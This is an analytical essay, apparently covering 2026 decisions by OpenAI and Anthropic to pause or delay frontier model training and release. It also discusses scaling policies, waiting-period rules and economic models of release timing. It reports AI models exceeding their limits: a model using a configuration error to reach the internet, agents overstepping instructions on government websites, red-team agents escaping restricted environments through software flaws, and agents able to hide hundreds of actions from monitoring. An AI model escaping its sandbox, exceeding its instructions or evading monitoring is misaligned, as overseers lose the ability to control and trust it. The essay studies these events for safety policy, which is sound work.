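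In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Staff stopped that training run two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

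Reports differ on how long this pause lasted. The Los Angeles Times dated the decision to Friday 25 September, six days before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI counted 11 days, which would put the start on 20 September, probably the day it stopped the first run.

OpenAI attributed the pause to the model that had reached the internet. A few hours before announcing it, the company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. News reports covered the two announcements together, which made the website incidents look like the cause of the pause. As Sterman noted, people tend to attribute an effect to whatever happened just before it.

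During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI said it fixed the problems before resuming training, and announced the restart on 23 October.

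The testing was useful, but OpenAI could have run the same tests while training continued. Stopping training had the narrower benefit of preventing models from exploiting the flaws before OpenAI repaired them.

It is less clear whether the repairs were enough. OpenAI had already tightened its network controls during the July pause, and a model got past them about two months later. Two weeks may have been too short, or the engineers may have fixed only the weaknesses they already knew about. OpenAI's monitoring had improved in one respect, since its own staff received an alert in September and acted within hours, whereas the victim had noticed the July intrusion.

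Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. They reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

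### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after a failure is more useful, but it may also keep trying when it meets a restriction.

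The timing was awkward, since Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day. The company had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November. The delay may have contributed to its weak autumn sales, but people familiar with the figures blamed the new model's poor reception.

This decision came at a much earlier stage than the one on GPT-4o. In both cases staff had doubts before the release, but in 2026 OpenAI acted on them. It may have learned from the earlier mistake, or been more careful because it was already under pressure over the break-ins. The warning was also stronger, since evidence that an agent ignores its limits is harder to dismiss than a feeling that a chatbot is slightly off.

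### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several measures that news reports often conflated. The main one was to delay pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

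In remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei also described two delays to models that Anthropic had already trained. The company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

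Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

The six-week delay applies to the start of the next model's training, although CyberScoop describes it as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and releasing new ones. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

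Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. Anthropic had also found less serious intrusions by its own models. It therefore delayed training after real warnings, but before the theft or loss of control that the delay was meant to prevent.

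Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, published before the announcement, had already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. Anthropic must therefore have made the decision within about three months of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving so many people away from building models is probably a better sign of commitment than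 the delay, because the company could have used their skilled labour to compete.

### Dates and evidence as conditions for resuming

The eight decisions in these episodes had different triggers, and the companies set different conditions for ending them.

| Decision | What stopped | Trigger | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Public use of a GPT-4o update | Behaviour after release | None, since the old version replaced it |
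| US government, June 2026 | Public use of two Anthropic models | Government order | The government's decision |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Some training | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's risk level | Stronger controls, after two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for top models | A model reached the internet | A confirmed fix and more red-teaming |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns | Meeting OpenAI's own standard |
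| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | No incident, according to Amodei | January, or later if progress is poor |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Use of new models in capability research | Concern about AI improving AI | 14 days |

A pause that ends on a set date is easy to understand and, if someone can see the records, easy to check. But waiting makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to look for problems. Ending a pause based on evidence fits its purpose better, but someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In every case except the government's order, the company that wanted to resume made that decision.

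Anthropic's training delay combines the two, since Amodei said the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The experiments give some reason to doubt that managers will use such an option. In the simulations that accompanied *The Experience Trap*, managers could revise their goals when a software project changed, but none did. The comparison is only an analogy, and Anthropic should find it easier to move its date because it announced in advance that the date may move.

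A wait also has to be long enough for problems to appear. Fourteen days would be enough to catch something like the September escape, which set off an alert within hours, but would do little about a fault like the Gemini intrusions, which took four months to become public. Two weeks without problems are also weak evidence that a new model is safe if staff do not give it the kind of work it will do later.

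Most of these decisions followed an incident, but the amount of harm varied. By the time OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, everyone using ChatGPT could have received bad advice. The July pause followed an attack on another company. The model that reached the internet in September did much less damage, so OpenAI could treat its escape as a near miss. Companies can learn more from near misses than from accidents because near misses happen more often and do less harm, but a company has to notice them and stop long enough to find the cause. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and Anthropic delayed a model that did not yet exist.

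### Were the pauses too short?

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay will hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress, and its model estimates an effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

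In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new AI model, while the delay happens once. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle of wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

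Anthropic says it wants to use the delay to make its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) harder to steal and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Six weeks could help with both, even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. Amodei defended the length of the delay, calling it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

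The disagreement about length reflects another about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland expects that the work will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate a slowdown with China.

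Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the argument about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone.

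Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would learn this. The experiments on delayed feedback support that doubt by analogy, because people who get slow or rare results tend to keep their initial strategy. Anthropic's promise would therefore do little unless something could change the company's belief in time.

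### Did the pauses serve the companies?

Anthropic made its announcement 11 days after its shares began trading, and that day they opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings about AI have repeatedly come close to product launches or fundraising. It also notes that the training delay first appeared in the prospectus as a risk to investors, and became a sign of leadership on safety after the listing.

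The timing is weak evidence of motive. Between 22 September and 30 November, Anthropic released three models, filed its prospectus and listed its shares, so almost any announcement would have been close to one of these events. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. The rise in the share price is also hard to interpret, because investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and funds that follow a major share index had to buy the stock that day. Still, it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

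A stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot check the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start training. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

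Anthropic has invited outside evaluators, including METR, to work inside the company with employee-like access, which could make such checks possible. thezvi says the access has so far fallen short of that promise, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for safety. His best example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He also believes that a company that behaves responsibly pressures others to follow, because job applicants and customers notice. But he agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants a government agency to be able to block unsafe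 models.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered talk of a slowdown beside the point and called for government-led regulation. Jain replied to doubts about OpenAI's judgement by saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for safety. Outsiders cannot assess that without knowing what the standard is and how far the model fell short.

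### What would have happened otherwise

A pause can look unnecessary because it worked. If OpenAI had kept training in September, another model might have found the same flaws and done real damage. It is also possible that nothing would have happened, or that staff would have stopped the next escape as quickly as the first. OpenAI's later record is consistent with all of these possibilities, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause.

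Companies could test some release decisions with a randomized comparison. For example, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it could have kept a random group of users on the old version for a few weeks and compared how the two groups fared. This would have measured the slower effects of flattery as well as users' first reactions, while exposing fewer people to the update. A company can't run the same comparison for a delay to training, because it has only one next model and can't both train it on schedule and delay it.

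The known cases are also a biased sample. Companies publicise some pauses and keep others quiet, and Amodei described the cost of holding back Mythos only months later. Outsiders seldom hear about the times when staff wanted a delay, managers refused and the release went well. Researchers therefore cannot estimate from five episodes how often companies stop when they should, or how often they stop unnecessarily.

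If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its safety work has fallen short, that would suggest that the condition has force. If it starts training on schedule, the work may have met the standard, or the company may have started only because the date arrived. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic published the standard before January and let its evaluators report whether the work met it.

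## Can rules set in advance do better than judgement in the moment?

People who write a rule in advance can allow for delays that they would overlook when deciding under pressure. In Paich and Sterman's simulated market, a fixed formula that raised capacity ahead of growth earned far more than most participants did. But a rule for AI fails if test results come too late, if the company can rewrite it when it becomes costly, or if the people who wrote it misjudged how fast AI would change. Company policies and laws are direct evidence about AI decisions, while economic models of when to release AI rest on assumptions and contain no data.

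### Setting the threshold below the danger level

Suppose a company scores its models on how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and believes a model scoring 100 needs stronger safeguards. Its best model's score doubles every four months. The company tests every three months, takes a month to analyse the results, and needs two more months to build the safeguards.

If a model scores just under the threshold, six months can pass before safeguards are ready: three until the next test, one for the analysis and two for the building. In that time the score multiplies by about 2.8. With a threshold of 100, it could reach 280 before the company had any protection. To have the safeguards ready at 100, the company must set the threshold at about 35. As a formula,

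threshold = danger level ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time).

If the company commits to pausing training as soon as it has analysed the results, the score no longer rises while engineers build the safeguards. This shortens the delay to four months, so the threshold can be 50. A company that will not pause has to start work on safeguards earlier.

Longer gaps between tests require a lower threshold, about 21 if the company tests every six months instead of every three. But some models will cross the lower threshold and never come near 100, and the company will have built safeguards it did not need.

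A company can instead schedule tests by capability, for example whenever it estimates that the score has risen by half. These tests come sooner when progress speeds up, but analysing the results and building safeguards still take three months. The threshold would then be about 40. If the doubling time fell to two months and nobody adjusted the rule, the score could reach about 170 before the safeguards were ready, compared with 280 under the three-month schedule. Testing by capability therefore reduces the effect of a wrong forecast but does not eliminate it.

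### Staged release with a decision at each stage

Because reports of harm arrive late, each stage of a staged release must last at least as long as serious harm takes to appear. The evidence from that stage can then determine the size of the next. If *n* users have completed the full waiting time without a report, the risk per user is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. A company willing to risk harming 30 people at the next stage could therefore admit 10 × *n* users.

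A release that began with 10,000 users could expand tenfold every three weeks if no harm was reported, reaching ten million users after nine weeks. Doubling every week would take ten weeks to reach ten million. The staged release also gives the company more complete evidence for each decision, because it has watched all its current users for three weeks before it admits more. Under weekly doubling, it would have watched at most a quarter of them for that long.

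This requires full reporting and early users who resemble later ones. The company should decide beforehand what it will do if reports arrive, because once a release is popular, its managers will have reasons to explain the reports away.

### The companies' own rules

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. To allow for delay, Anthropic would test its models every three months, and the tests were supposed to give warning while a model could still be scaled up sixfold before becoming dangerous.

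Both allowances caused trouble within about a year. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, low-quality testing. It also said that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, and better tests may well be worth a longer wait. But a longer interval requires a larger buffer, and Anthropic could not reliably measure the existing one.

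OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of further training on a finished model. It planned to design these tests to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level.

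OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. The Critical level was one reason for the company's pause in July 2026. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

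Anthropic's original policy said that the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and release whenever Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

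Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models are available by the time such long studies finish.

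No choice of threshold can solve this problem of delay, because if a study takes longer than the gap between models, its results always describe an older model. Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards as a safety margin while it was in doubt. It complained that doubtful results did little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic also said it might be unable to meet its strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Government action had been slow. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

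Competition was another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". As in the race experiment, this reasoning can be right for each company even though all would be safer if everyone held back.

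Anthropic still has a narrower commitment to delay development and release as needed if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so these conditions may seldom hold.

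In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In November it did so, pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its unconditional promise is gone, and outside the narrow commitment it now relies on judgement in the moment.

The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That determination could come long after staff begin using the model. If reports are six months apart, the first to cover a model may also appear just as its successor is replacing it.

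thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The revision shows that a company can abandon a voluntary rule before the rule requires a costly pause. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and one gave the trust more say over outside reviews, so frequent revision does not always mean a weaker policy.

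### Waiting periods and withdrawal in law

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Thirty days is long enough for many tests of what a model can do, but far too short for the kind of laboratory trial Anthropic described.

In practice the government has gone further. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two models that month, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in October 2026. In early November officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what finding would delay a model or what would end the delay.

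The European Union's AI Act sets no waiting period for general-purpose models, but it has a threshold that takes delay into account. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models and ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

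Amodei proposes further legislation in his November essay, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Releasing a model to learn about it

The power to withdraw a model is useful only if someone discovers the harm while withdrawal can still stop it. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that wider use reveals harm sooner, so faster release can sometimes be the more cautious choice.

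In his model, a single planner chooses what share of the population uses AI in each of two periods. Using the AI brings a benefit, but if it is harmful, the damage is greater. The planner does not know beforehand whether it is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of people using it, so releasing it to half the population gives a 50% chance. The planner then chooses the share for the second period.

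Suppose the benefit is 1 per period if everyone uses the AI, damage would be 4, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. The table shows the share of people who should get the AI in the first period. The shares are calculated directly from Gans's payoffs, because two of the solutions printed in his manuscript contain algebra errors.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | Planner can't learn from use | Planner learns, release reversible | Planner learns, release irreversible |
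|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | 69% |
| 27% | Nobody | Everyone | 45% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 40% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

At a 27% chance of harm, the expected damage is 1.08, slightly more than the benefit of 1, so a planner who could learn nothing would release nothing. If release is reversible, the planner can accept an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period for a chance, valued at about 0.66, to enjoy the benefit safely in the second. If release is irreversible, everyone who starts using a harmful AI keeps suffering from it, so the planner compromises by releasing it to 45% of people. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who can learn from an irreversible release withholds the AI from some people who would have received it immediately if learning were impossible.

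Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, where time alone reveals the harm. The planner then learns nothing extra from wider release, and has reason to wait if the release can't be undone. He thinks laboratory tests suit products such as drugs and building materials, but may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, for example when students start using AI to do their assignments.

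Two of Gans's assumptions favour early release. He assumes that any harm found in the first period is known before the second decision, so late reports weaken his case unless the planner also waits. He also assumes that the planner needs to release the AI to everyone to be sure of finding the harm, but if 10,000 users would be enough, there is little reason to expose ten million.

Whether a release is reversible depends partly on how the company makes the model available. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it ran the model on its own servers, but no company can recall weights that people have downloaded.

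### Testing on a few people first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow a small test to reveal most of what a full release would. In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information is

(testers ÷ *K*)^α,

where *K* is the number of testers needed to be certain and α is less than 1. If *K* is a million and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of success and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first testers are the most informative, so some testing is worthwhile even when the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

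Guerreiro and colleagues then ask how a regulator should control a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A tax on harm works poorly, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax based on the developer's own beliefs fails too, because the developer can pay less by pretending to be more worried. The best policy has two stages and doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator requires a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve full release or order withdrawal.

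This result assumes that there is one developer, that the regulator's beliefs are the right ones to use, and that test results arrive before the second decision. The model allows for short-term effects that differ from long-term ones, but not for a test that ends before any useful sign of harm has appeared. It also assumes that release is reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case with no second period, where the regulator permits the AI if the expected benefits outweigh the harm and otherwise bans it. This leaves out the partial release that Gans found useful.

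They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, announced in April 2026, as an example of such a test. Anthropic chose how many people would get access, whereas a regulator would choose under their proposal. Their own model predicts that a developer left to itself will release to too many people, because it bears only a small part of the harm.

### A short pause at the end

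In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks when people should release AI far more capable than any human, counting only the effects on people alive today. If their average remaining life is 40 years, and medicine developed by AI could extend it to 1,400, releasing the AI immediately would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded 97%. This result depends heavily on whom he counts. Bostrom notes earlier work in which counting all possible future generations could justify very long delays.

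Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research continues, and compares this gain with the deaths that occur during the wait. His answer for many cases is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause briefly before releasing it fully. Safety researchers can learn most once they have the real system to study, so he assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. If safety progress were steady, a pause before the system existed would be just as useful.

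By this reasoning, a wait after training, such as Anthropic's 14 days, is better timed than a delay before training. However, Bostrom's pauses are far longer and concern a much more powerful system.

Bostrom also compares a fixed date with a rule that depends on tests. Before any test, the planner considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. The chance that a system fails each test equals its true risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a second to about 12%, even if nothing else has changed. A planner who follows the results can release early if tests keep going well and wait if they go badly, which no fixed date allows. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

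He also lists ways a pause could backfire. One that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work may move to less careful developers, or into military programmes that the pause exempts. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be explosive when it ends.

### Companies that adapt to the rule

A waiting period can also change what companies do before it starts. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies that each want to release first because the first gains a larger market share. Competition makes both release earlier than is best for society. A minimum safety standard can fix this, but a compulsory wait makes matters worse. If companies must wait a month after declaring a model ready, each declares a month earlier to keep its place. The model reaches the public on the same day as before,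 but with a month less work done on it.

The result depends on Qi's assumption that companies stop improving the model during the wait. If staff can keep fixing faults, as Anthropic and OpenAI did during their pauses, the month is not wasted. Qi also assumes that better models always do less harm, whereas companies wrote their safety frameworks because they were concerned that more capable models could do more harm. The general warning still applies, since a company that knows the date of a test can change its schedule around it.

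*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) objects more broadly to rules that sort AI systems into risk categories, arguing that companies learn to design around the categories and that harm moves to places where regulators are not looking. The paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens. The 2026 intrusions illustrate a related problem. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, but a misconfigured test environment connected its models to the internet, and no capability threshold would have detected the misconfiguration.

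### Rules built on the wrong assumptions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that it made sense to delay strict laws in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed legislation might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now wants independent testing of the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Waiting also had a drawback, as he believes current policy is at least a year behind the technology.

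Judgement in the moment can rest on the same wrong assumptions as a rule. If a manager thinks that capability doubles every four months, their judgement will be wrong in the same way as a rule based on that figure. The manager could notice the error and correct it, though late feedback makes that less likely. A rule at least records the assumption where other people can check it.

One compromise is to let staff use their judgement to make a rule stricter but not looser. They could extend a waiting period or stop a release before a threshold is reached, but they would need approval from someone outside the company to shorten the wait. Anthropic is free to pause at any time, which covers the first part. Outside approval would need a regulator or another outside body with the power to refuse.

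Companies can also find out in advance when a rule would fail, and Paz recommends simulating regulations before using them. With a few minutes in a spreadsheet, the company with a threshold of 35 would find that its rule works as long as capability takes at least four months to double. Its staff would then know to recalculate the threshold as soon as the doubling time fell below that.
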